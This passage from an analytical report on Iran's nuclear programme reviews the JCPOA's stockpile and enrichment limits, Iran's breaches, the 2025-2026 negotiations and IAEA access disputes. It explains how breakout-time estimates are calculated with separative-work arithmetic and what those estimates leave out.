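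Russian fuel assemblies for Russian-built reactors did not count toward the 300-kilogram limit. Fuel that Iran made itself would be exempt only if a technical working group agreed that it could not readily be converted back into gas, and the group had a year to work out the criteria. Iran also had uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, left from making fuel for its research reactor in Tehran. It had to turn this into fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it to 3.67 percent or less. Scrap had to be exported or diluted to the same level. New 19.75 percent material for the reactor would arrive about 5 kilograms at a time, and only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had used the previous delivery.

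Iran still could not get all of its enriched uranium into these categories by Implementation Day. Chin and Lincy report that Iran was allowed to leave out material in nuclear waste and contamination in laboratory equipment, citing an IAEA document circulated in December 2016. Such exemptions make sense because uranium that is hard to recover adds little to a breakout. But they made the limit depend partly on what a committee considered recoverable, as well as on weight. The limit did not cover natural uranium, and Iran had about 550 tonnes of it as hexafluoride.

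### The breaches of 2019 to 2021

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, according to a chronology from the United States Institute of Peace. On 3 May 2019 the United States threatened sanctions against anyone who helped Iran sell or exchange its surplus uranium. The Security Council had exempted these exports from its own sanctions, but that did not protect buyers from American ones. The threat made compliance harder, but Iran could still have diluted the surplus. Iran chose to exceed the limits instead, and presented each step as a reversible response to the American withdrawal.

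| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeds the stock limit |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriches to 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Installs advanced centrifuges beyond those permitted |
| 7 November 2019 | Begins feeding uranium into centrifuges at Fordow |
| 5 January 2020 | Announces that it no longer accepts any limit on centrifuge numbers |
| 4 January 2021 | Resumes enrichment to 20%, at Fordow |
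| 13 April 2021 | Announces enrichment to 60% |

The move to 4.5 percent changed little by itself, raising the share of the enrichment work for weapons grade already done from 59 to about 64 percent. The growth of the stock mattered more. In September 2020, Iran was still operating no more than 5,060 IR-1 machines at Natanz, despite its announcement in January, and had made only limited use of better ones. But its stock had reached 2,105 kilograms of uranium, about ten times the limit, and USIP puts its breakout time at three to four months, down from twelve. This is close to a test of the agreement without its stock limit, except that Iran had also raised the enrichment level slightly and reopened Fordow.

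Up to that point, Iran's steps were small and well publicized. Two analysts at the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit group, saw them as a calibrated effort to win sanctions relief, not a dash for a bomb. Iran changed course after its nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November 2020. It enriched uranium to 20 percent and then to 60 percent, which is most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that amount contains more than ten significant quantities.

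Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in April 2021 that Iran could reverse its breaches in two to three months. That is plausible for the uranium, which Iran could dilute or export, and for the centrifuges, which it could put back into storage. But its engineers would still know what they had learned about building better centrifuges, so the 2015 limits would no longer have kept the breakout time at a year.

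### A cap or zero enrichment

In the talks of 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration wanted Iran to do no enrichment at all. In February 2026 it also demanded that Iran's nuclear facilities be dismantled and its enriched uranium gas removed, according to Davenport (2026) in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and then enrich to as much as 20 percent for research reactors, using up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges. It would keep no stock of enriched gas and would dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent.

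Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, objected that 20 percent was more than five times the 2015 cap. Davenport also considered the proposal too permissive, but she thinks he focused too much on the enrichment level and too little on the offer not to accumulate material. The centrifuges were arguably the proposal's weakest part. Thirty cascades of about 170 IR-6s would provide about 30,000 SWU a year, six times the capacity allowed in 2015. In theory, that is enough to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade for one weapon in under ten weeks, even without a stockpile of enriched uranium.

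The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, argues that only a permanent ban on enrichment is reliable, because enriching uranium to 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. That figure is correct for each kilogram, but a state also needs enough material for a weapon. Producing the stock allowed in 2015 took about 950 SWU, less than a fifth of the work needed for one weapon. FDD's claim that Iran has no civil need to enrich is stronger, because a plant of 5,060 IR-1s could supply only about 4 percent of the enrichment that a large power reactor needs each year.

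A ban is also easier to verify than a cap. Under a ban, any centrifuge enriching uranium is a breach, whereas under the JCPOA inspectors had to measure the enrichment level, account for the stock in every chemical form and check which machines were running. Nephew's point about replacement centrifuges also supports a ban, since a country with no legal enrichment has no innocent reason to make the parts. A ban has less of an advantage if the plant is secret, because inspectors must find it before they can check compliance with either rule.

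Zero enrichment also does not restore the breakout time that the JCPOA provided. *Coming Up Short* estimates that Iran, starting with no enriched uranium and no installed centrifuges, would need only six or seven months to produce material for a weapon. The estimate assumes that Iran has enough advanced machines on hand or can make them quickly, which outsiders cannot currently check. If the assumption is right, a ban on enrichment would have to cover centrifuge manufacture as well.

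The main argument for a cap is that Iran has accepted one before. It kept to the 3.67 percent limit for about three and a half years, but it has consistently refused a deal that required zero enrichment. Witkoff said that when he offered free reactor fuel for life, the Iranians called it "an assault on our dignity". Davenport explains that Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran also had little reason to rely on American fuel after the United States left one agreement and joined Israel's strikes in June 2025 during negotiations on another.

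FDD warned in February 2026 that temporary concessions to Iran become permanent, citing the "token enrichment" that negotiators accepted in 2013 and expanded in 2015. The JCPOA's expiry dates give this some support, since after 15 years Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked, to any level. But a temporary ban also expires, and after the war that began in February 2026, the United States and Iran were reportedly bargaining over how long one would last. FDD Action (2026), the institute's advocacy affiliate, reported in June that the American demand had fallen from 20 years to between 12 and 15, while Iran was insisting on five.

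The American position became less clear in the autumn. On 10 November 1news.az's *Media: U.S. and Iran discuss preliminary agreement on nuclear program* relayed an Al Arabiya report that Washington had accepted enrichment up to 3.67 percent under a plan from Qatar and Pakistan. Neither government confirmed it. Five days later Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing any nuclear details, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Later that month Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* relayed another Al Arabiya report, which said Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a broader settlement,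 but he refused to send the uranium enriched to 60 percent abroad.

The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged Washington on 1 December to consider letting Iran keep limited enrichment in exchange for guarantees of free navigation. Trump had said in November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). He repeated this in early December, in remarks quoted in India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*, while Iran's foreign ministry insisted that it would not discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the American naval blockade ended.

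## Breakout time and how it is calculated

The 2015 limits were meant to guarantee a breakout time of one year. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the outline deal of April 2015, defined breakout time as the time Iran would take to "acquire enough fissile material for one weapon". For a state that enriches uranium, that material is weapons-grade uranium, and most analysts take one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough.

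### What the clock measures

Breakout time starts when the state begins using its plants to make weapons-grade uranium. It ends when the state has enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out. The state would then have to turn the gas into metal parts, combine them with the rest of the device and, if it wanted a missile warhead, make the device fit and work on a missile. The association expects these steps to take several months or longer.

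American intelligence agencies estimated the time for these other steps separately. In 2015 they thought the steps would take Iran about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). They also assumed that Iran could work on the device while it enriched the uranium, so the total was still about a year.

Breakout time can therefore fall without an equal fall in the time to a weapon. By March 2022 the American estimate of breakout time had fallen to as little as a week, but a State Department official still put the remaining steps at about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, without explaining his assumptions. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*, a 2026 report on American intelligence, also gives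 a time to a weapon, so readers cannot compare its figure with a breakout time of a week.

Breakout time also differs from nuclear latency, the specialists' term for the expertise, industry and equipment a state could draw on if it decided to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies have judged since 2007 that Iran has this general capacity. Iran's breakout time has ranged from a week to a year since then, because it depends on how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges the country has at a given moment.

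### The basic calculation

A rough estimate needs only four numbers:

breakout time = (work needed for one significant quantity − work already done on the stock) ÷ capacity per year + set-up time

Work is measured in separative work units (SWU), and set-up time is the time the operator needs to prepare the plant to start producing weapons-grade material. The subtraction is valid only if the analyst assumes the same concentration of uranium-235 in the waste throughout, here 0.3 percent, and counts only the part of the stock that the first weapon would use.

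Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). About 950 of those have already gone into the 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to 3.67 percent, that the 2015 agreement allowed, which leaves 4,450. The 5,060 permitted centrifuges would take 10.6 months to do this work at 1 SWU each per year, or 11.7 months at 0.9 SWU. A few weeks of set-up bring the total to about a year.

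The table varies one input at a time to show how much each affects breakout time. The first row is the 2015 case at 1 SWU per machine, and no row includes set-up time.

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6 months |
| Each machine does 0.66 SWU a year | 16.0 months |
| Each machine does 1.3 SWU a year | 8.1 months |
| Twice as many machines | 5.3 months |
| No enriched stock | 12.8 months |
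| 600 kg of stock at 3.67% | 8.3 months |
| 1,200 kg of stock at 3.67% | 4.5 months |
| 300 kg of stock at 19.75% | 1.2 months |
| 20 kg of uranium-235 is enough for a weapon | 8.0 months |

The enrichment level of the stock has the largest effect on breakout time. The same weight of gas shortens it by about two months at 3.67 percent enrichment and by more than eleven months at 19.75 percent. Capacity has the next largest effect. Breakout time is the remaining work divided by capacity, so doubling capacity halves the time, whether the operator adds machines or gets more out of each. Doubling a small stock of low-enriched uranium cuts the time by only about a fifth.

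The dispute in the last row is more about physics than about Iran. Alan Kuperman, the critic who objected to leaving the spare centrifuges intact, also argued that a bomb might need less than 25 kilograms. Nephew replied in his Brookings commentary that a state risking so much on its first bomb would want to be certain it worked, and would not skimp on material. The official estimate depended on this guess about Iran's behaviour, though it is a reasonable one.

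Before the agreement, Iran had more centrifuges and far more enriched uranium. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen (2015) started from about 9,000 working centrifuges, each producing 1 SWU a year, and a requirement of 5,000 SWU for one weapon, which gives six to seven months from natural uranium. A requirement of 5,400 SWU gives a little over seven months. Iran also had between 7.5 and 8 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to about 3.5 percent, several times what a first weapon would use. Starting from that material leaves about 2,000 SWU, which would take 9,000 centrifuges 2.6 months, while Heinonen gives three months.

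Another 9,000 centrifuges were installed but idle. He estimated that if Iran had started them too, breakout time would have fallen to between four and six weeks. He said that adding 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m machines, at 5 SWU a year each, would cut it by a further third. By his figures, the cut would be only a little over a fifth, because capacity would rise from 18,000 to 23,000 SWU a year.

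### Why the estimates differed

In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate that Iran was about two months from breakout. In June, an Iranian website that generally presented the government's position published a study that estimated at least 18 months. The Iran Primer's *Nuclear Timelines* gives a longer estimate from the same study, 36 to 42 months, because the study used "breakout" to mean every step up to a finished weapon.

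The 18-month estimate covered enrichment alone, so it can be compared with Kerry's two-month estimate. Albright and Stricker replaced the study's assumptions one by one in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* (2014). They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that publishes its own breakout estimates.

| Assumption | Time |
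|---|---|
| Iran's study: 10,000 SWU needed, 9,000 machines, natural uranium | 12 to 18 months, plus 6 for set-up |
| 6,000 SWU needed | 6.7 to 10.5 months |
| Iran starts from its 3.5% uranium | 2.2 to 3.5 months |
| Iran uses all 18,000 installed IR-1 machines | 1.1 to 1.8 months |
| Set-up takes some weeks | 2 to 3 months |

The Iranian authors first calculated that one weapon would require 6,000 SWU, then raised the figure to 10,000 to allow for inefficiency, which they had already included in their estimate of each machine's output. Leaving out the stock of enriched uranium made a larger difference, a factor of about three. That choice is the hardest to defend, because a government in a hurry would not start from natural uranium when it had tonnes of enriched material in store. The correction for set-up time is harder to check, because Albright and Stricker considered the subject too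 sensitive to discuss in detail.

Kerry's estimate counted installed centrifuges as well as operating ones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Most of the gap between the two-month and 18-month estimates therefore came from disagreement over which centrifuges and material Iran would use, rather than from the physics.

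The United States and Iran also disagreed about the output of a single IR-1. Heinonen and Henderson report that the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran 0.66. A low figure suited Iran because it made any given number of centrifuges look less dangerous. But in August 2014 Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the machines yielded somewhat under 2 SWU. Heinonen and Henderson assume he was counting the weight of hexafluoride instead of uranium, and convert his figure to 1.3. At that rate the permitted plant would need seven or eight months for breakout.

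Inspection data showed IR-1s occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. Nephew thought 1 was a fair average, because Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and had little reason to run its machines below capacity. Years of operating records are better evidence than one remark whose units are uncertain, so Washington's figure was probably about right.

The American government's treatment of the 1,000 or so IR-2m centrifuges in storage is more open to criticism. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), report that the Department of Energy assumed Iran would bring back stored IR-1s during a breakout but not the IR-2ms. Their model gives a breakout time of 12.4 months under that assumption, close to the official estimate of 12 months. The model gives seven to eight months if Iran also reinstalls the IR-2ms over three months.

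The simple formula gives a similar answer. At 3.6 SWU each, the IR-2ms would add 3,600 SWU a year to a plant already producing 5,060. If they contributed nothing for the first three months and ran at full capacity after that, breakout would take 7.4 months.

Albright and Burkhard thought Iran would likely reinstall its IR-2m centrifuges because they broke down less than the IR-1 and Iran had many of them. They add that Iran restarted a cascade of IR-2m machines early in its 2019 breaches. This is fairly good evidence, though Iran was then applying public pressure, not racing to a bomb. By contrast, Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, wrote in 2021 that Iran would probably have relied on less efficient machines in a breakout if it had not gained experience with better ones after 2019. State Department officials later accepted that this experience had a lasting effect and,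 according to the Congressional Research Service, expected a restored agreement to give a breakout time of less than a year.

Some of the disagreement was about what kind of estimate people wanted. Albright and Burkhard describe their estimate as a realistic minimum, or credible worst case, not an average. By that standard, leaving out the best machines in storage was a mistake. Leaving them out could be defended in an estimate of what Iran was most likely to do, but officials presented "at least one year" as a minimum.

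The simple formula also comes close to the official figure partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancel in the 2015 case. It assumes the centrifuges work together perfectly, which Albright and Burkhard warn makes breakout look too fast for a programme like Iran's. It also leaves out the stored IR-1s, which makes breakout look too slow.

### Why the target was one year

Lengthening breakout time is useful only if other governments can do something with the extra time. They must first notice that a breakout has begun, then agree on a response and carry it out:

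breakout time > time to detect + time to act

Colin Kahl, in a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, included this condition in his definition of a "breakout capability". Under this definition, a state has the capability once it can produce the material so quickly or so secretly that others could not detect the attempt and respond in time.

Heinonen, who had been in charge of the IAEA's safeguards, estimated that inspectors would notice a breakout within two weeks at worst if Iran did not try to conceal it. The agency would confirm the finding with Iran, and its Board of Governors would need another week or two to take formal action, such as referring the case to the Security Council. With a breakout time of a year, that would leave about eleven months.

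If Iran hid its activity, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are traces collected at the site that can reveal higher enrichment. Laboratory results would take at least two months. If they were suspicious, inspectors would need a second set of samples and an explanation from Iran, which would take at least another month. Heinonen concluded that governments would have "only three or four months to act". This is consistent with the breakout time of seven to eight months he had calculated for the 6,500 centrifuges then under discussion. With a breakout time of a full year, the same steps would leave eight or nine months. He also warned that a dispute over whether Iran had broken the agreement could go on for many months, but gave no upper limit.

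According to a commentary from the Washington Institute, the research organisation that published his fact sheet, analysts can calculate how machines, output and stock affect breakout time, but the warning governments get also depends on when they discover the violation. A breakout time of 12 months gives 12 months' warning only if governments discover the violation on the first day.

The one-year figure did not come from adding up these stages. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* traces its first prominent mention to January 2014, when Gary Samore, who had recently left the White House, suggested that the administration would "settle for" a year. He thought a year would be more than enough time to destroy the plant. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reported that in April Kerry still indicated he might accept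 six to twelve months, and called the measure arbitrary and highly political. By October Kerry was calling a minimum of a year "a very clear standard".

A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service that the measure had helped to structure the negotiations and had also helped in "selling it politically". Voters could understand a round number more easily than eight months or fourteen. The political appeal of a 12-month target does not make it unreasonable, but the reasoning about detection and response supports a range, not exactly 12 months.

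The breakout time a government should aim for within that range depends on how it plans to respond. Iran International's *US Officials* reported in 2022 that Robert Einhorn, a former State Department arms-control official, thought six months was enough to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary. Albright and Stricker wrote that few responses, even military ones, could be organised in less than six to twelve months. The Princeton physicist Robert Goldston argued that no new sanctions would change the mind of a government that had already decided to break out openly. If he is right, a longer breakout time helps diplomats only a little, and a year is useful mainly because it gives time to prepare an attack. The Wisconsin Project drew the same conclusion, and criticised supporters of the target for not always admitting that it depended on a threat of force.

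The target was also temporary. The White House promised the one-year minimum for at least ten years. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2015 that agreed limits would hold Iran's capacity steady in years 11 to 13 as well. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, contradicts this. The Institute had seen the confidential plan Iran gave the IAEA, under which capacity would grow to about 14,500 SWU a year by the end of year 13. That is roughly three times the 2016 level, so the report divides 12 months by three to estimate a breakout time of four months. It acknowledges that simple division may make the time look too short, but breakout at that capacity would still have taken less than a year.

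### From two months to less than a week

Before the interim deal of November 2013, analysts usually put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. Some estimates were shorter. Albright's institute calculated 1.0 to 1.6 months without the interim deal and about two months with it, and Jones gave six weeks in *Washington's Comprehensive Solution to Iran's Nuclear Program Destined to Be Neither* (2014). For mid-2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the limits, the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* cited expert assessments of three to four months. The last official estimate before the strikes of June 2025 came in May from the Defense Intelligence Agency, around the time of its *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025).

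| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| April 2015 | 2 to 3 months | White House |
| January 2016 | 12 months | US government |
| February 2020 | 3.1 to 4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| Mid-2020 | 3 to 4 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
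| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | Defense Intelligence Agency |

The basic calculation explains most of these changes. By early 2020 Iran had about 1,100 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent. If most of it was near 4.5 percent, as Albright and Burkhard thought likely, Iran no longer needed natural uranium for a first weapon. Going from 4.5 percent to weapons grade takes about 1,660 SWU, or just under four months for the 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz. Including the 1,044 at Fordow, as the Arms Control Association did, shortens the time to a little over three months.

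Breakout time fell to a week mainly because Iran began making 60 percent uranium in 2021. Turning that material into one significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 130 SWU, so even the plant allowed in 2015 could do it in about nine days. Iran had many more advanced machines by then, and the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* estimated that in late 2024 Iran could make enough for five or six bombs in less than two weeks. With so little work left, a limit on centrifuges would have added very little time, since even halving the 2015 plant would have added only nine days.

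A single figure for the first weapon also doesn't show how the pace changes afterwards. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* estimated that, at an earlier stage of the build-up when Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for only one weapon, it could have enough for a second within a month, a third after a month and a half, a fourth after 2.75 months and a fifth after six. The uranium for the fourth and fifth would have taken longer to produce than that for the third because Iran would by then have used up its more highly enriched material.

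Once breakout took less than a week, Iran could in principle have finished before the IAEA confirmed that it had started. Heinonen had allowed up to two weeks for detecting even an open violation. An unnamed senior American diplomat, quoted by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, warned that breakout time was approaching "the margin of error", since inspectors visited only about once a week and Iran did not keep the cameras running reliably.

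## What a breakout figure leaves out

Both supporters and opponents of the 2015 agreement objected to breakout estimates well before Iran's estimated breakout time fell to a week. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association, who supported the agreement, thought the figure could make Iran look closer to a bomb than it was. Gary Gambill of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who opposed the deal during negotiations, thought a promise of one year made the deal look safer than it would be.

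### Capacity without intent

Breakout time measures what a state could do, whatever its leaders have decided. Davenport and Masterson note that every country has a breakout time, including those nobody suspects of wanting a bomb.

Iran's capacity changed quickly after May 2019, so that period is a fair test of this objection. By June 2020, estimates of its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six. The State Department reported that year that Iran had not decided to build a weapon and was not doing the main work of designing one. Iran had also told the IAEA about its breaches in advance. Someone who knew only the breakout figure would have thought Iran was moving steadily towards a bomb.

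That assessment came before Iran began enriching to 20 percent and then 60 percent in 2021, so it doesn't cover the steepest part of the fall in breakout time. But evidence from 2025 supports a similar conclusion. The IAEA completed a long investigation of Iran's past activities around the time the Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at probably less than a week. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the IAEA found clear violations of Iran's safeguards obligations but no evidence of a current illicit nuclear programme.

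Breakout time is still worth calculating because a government can change its mind faster than it can build an enrichment plant, and outsiders may not notice the change. If they have misjudged its intentions, its existing capacity determines how much time they have to respond. Davenport and Masterson accept this, and want to combine the limits with efforts to change how Iran's leaders weigh the advantages and drawbacks of a weapon. Their objection is a good reason not to treat breakout time as a forecast.

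### Material for one untested weapon

Breakout time also leaves out the work of turning the enriched uranium into a weapon. American officials have estimated that this would take about another year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and about two years in total for a bomb, so breakout would be only about a quarter of the time needed.

Breakout time reasonably ends when the material is produced, because that is the last step outsiders can time with much confidence. Enrichment happens in large plants that inspectors visit, while the later work could happen in places they have never seen. Davenport and Masterson, who make the objection, concede that a state could hide this later work more easily and that outsiders would find its progress harder to measure.

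The assumption that a state would break out to build just one weapon is harder to defend. Testing its only device would leave Iran with none, while keeping it would mean relying on an untested design. FPRI distinguishes nominal breakout time, which covers one significant quantity, from effective breakout time, which covers enough material for a state to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. It judges that two bombs' worth would be enough only if the first test succeeded, and that even three would be a gamble.

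How much the one-weapon assumption matters depends on the stock of enriched uranium. It made the 2015 agreement look weaker than it was. Under the agreement's limits, the basic formula gives 10.6 months for the first significant quantity, but Iran would have had to make each later one from natural uranium, which takes another 12.8 months, so three would have taken about three years. By June 2025 the assumption made little difference, because Iran had more than enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for all three. Bringing them to weapons grade would have taken about 390 SWU, which Iran's more than 20,000 centrifuges could have supplied in about a week even if each had worked only as fast as an IR-1.

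### Secret plants and slow growth

A breakout calculation covers only the plants and material that inspectors know about. A state could instead enrich uranium at a secret site, a move analysts call a "sneak-out". Iran's plant at Fordow became public only in 2009, when American officials said it could produce enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

Before the 2015 agreement, Heinonen warned that Iran might have thousands of additional IR-2m centrifuges, or the parts for them, outside its declared plants. If there were 3,000, each doing 3.6 SWU a year, they could produce one significant quantity from natural uranium in six months. The official one-year breakout estimate would not have changed, because it covered only known machines. FPRI adds that better centrifuges make this problem worse, because a plant needs fewer of them and is therefore smaller and harder to find.

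To help detect secret plants, inspectors under the agreement monitored the supply chain as well as the known plants. They tracked Iran's uranium ore concentrate and its production of rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge components. A secret plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors might notice missing uranium or components before they knew where the plant was.

This protection ended long before the war. Iran stopped allowing these checks in February 2021 and had the remaining monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. The IAEA then lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuge production and stocks, meaning an unbroken record of what exists and where it is. It states in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it cannot restore that record. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*,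 had already warned that inspectors were less able to detect a diversion to undeclared sites. Later breakout estimates therefore covered only the known plants, and nobody could check how much they missed.

A "creep-out" is slower than a breakout and can happen in full view. The state expands its program within the rules, or breaks them in steps too small to look like a breakout. FPRI thought that a limit on stocks invited this, because Iran would have to keep giving up material it had already made, and could stop and blame a fault in a conversion plant or a delayed shipment. If Iran had reached the 300-kilogram limit and then kept everything the permitted plant made for another seven months, it would have had about 1,200 kilograms, and its breakout time would have fallen from 10.6 months to 4.5. A limit on machines is harder to evade gradually, since an operator has to install new ones.

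Breakout time reveals a creep-out quite well if analysts recalculate it after each inspection. They did so from 2019 onwards, and the published estimates fell as Iran's stock grew. But governments had no agreed response to a fall from twelve months to nine, or from nine to six. FPRI had anticipated this problem, observing that Iran might expect nobody to start a war over its failure to ship uranium abroad.

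### The pressure to strike

Davenport and Masterson warned that breakout estimates create the impression that outsiders must stop a state before it has one significant quantity, and that governments may use this impression to justify a strike. They argued that an attack would only delay Iran's programme and might persuade its leaders that they needed a weapon to deter another attack.

FPRI drew nearly the opposite lesson. It doubted that diplomacy could stop a government already racing for a bomb, so it argued for deterring the government from starting. A short breakout time might help, because Iran would know that the United States could respond only with a prompt attack. Deterrence works only if Iran believes both that the threat is real and that it will be left alone if it holds back.

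A breakout time of less than a week leaves none of the margin the one-year target was meant to provide. Governments that don't expect to detect a breakout in time have to accept the risk, negotiate the capacity away or attack before a breakout begins. Israel attacked in June 2025, a month after the American estimate of less than a week. This sequence fits Davenport and Masterson's warning but doesn't show that the estimate caused the attack.

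FPRI also pointed out that the formula treats all plants alike, although some would survive bombing better than others. It expected Iran to attempt a breakout at Fordow, which is deep underground, because the larger plant at Natanz was too exposed. A slow breakout at a plant that bombs could not reach might be more dangerous than a fast one at Natanz.

### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its attacks that day, and the bombing prevented the visit. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

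The IAEA published its last estimate of Iran's stock that September. It covers uranium in the form of hexafluoride gas on the day the attacks began:

| Enrichment level | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The decimals make the figures look more certain than the agency claimed they were. The agency combined Iran's declarations and its own checks up to 12 June with estimates based on how the plants had run before.

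Satellite images showed extensive damage at Natanz, and the IAEA expected that Fordow had suffered very significant damage too. If so, FPRI had overestimated how well Fordow's depth would protect it. But the images could not show how many centrifuges still worked or where the uranium was. On the first day of the attacks, Foreign Minister Araghchi had written that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

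Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. Over the following months, it admitted inspectors to nearly all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, the IAEA reported that it had no access to any of the four declared enrichment plants. It had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but without access it could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

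The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again the next day. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the inspectors did not return to the bombed sites.

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any measure in the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely.

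The agency was blunter in its next report, on 13 November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency as saying it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material from peaceful use. The agency did not find that Iran had diverted any, but inspectors cannot rule it out because they have not seen the material since June 2025. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, and seventeen months had passed by the November report.

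The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described a "widespread impression" in June 2026 that the stock was still near Isfahan. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If that uranium is enriched to 60 percent, it contains nearly five significant quantities. Less is known about the fourth enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

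Iran blames the attacks for all this. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, telling the Board in November that the bombing of safeguarded facilities caused the loss of continuity of knowledge. He is right about the uranium, which inspectors were still checking in June 2025. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, also says the strikes damaged the verification regime. But the agency lost track of centrifuge production years earlier because of Iran's own decisions, and since the strikes Iran has refused to report on what survived.

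Neither side had changed its position by the end of November. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the same Board meeting. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

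### The formula without its inputs

Using the basic formula now requires knowing how much of Iran's uranium stock and how many of its centrifuges survived, and outsiders know neither. The table therefore gives the time to produce one significant quantity under different assumptions, excluding set-up time. A capacity of 1,000 SWU a year takes about 170 IR-6 centrifuges, and 30,000 SWU takes about 5,000.

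| Best material available | Work remaining | At 1,000 SWU a year | At 30,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60% | 130 SWU | 7 weeks | Less than 2 days |
| Uranium at 5% | 1,800 SWU | 22 months | 3 weeks |
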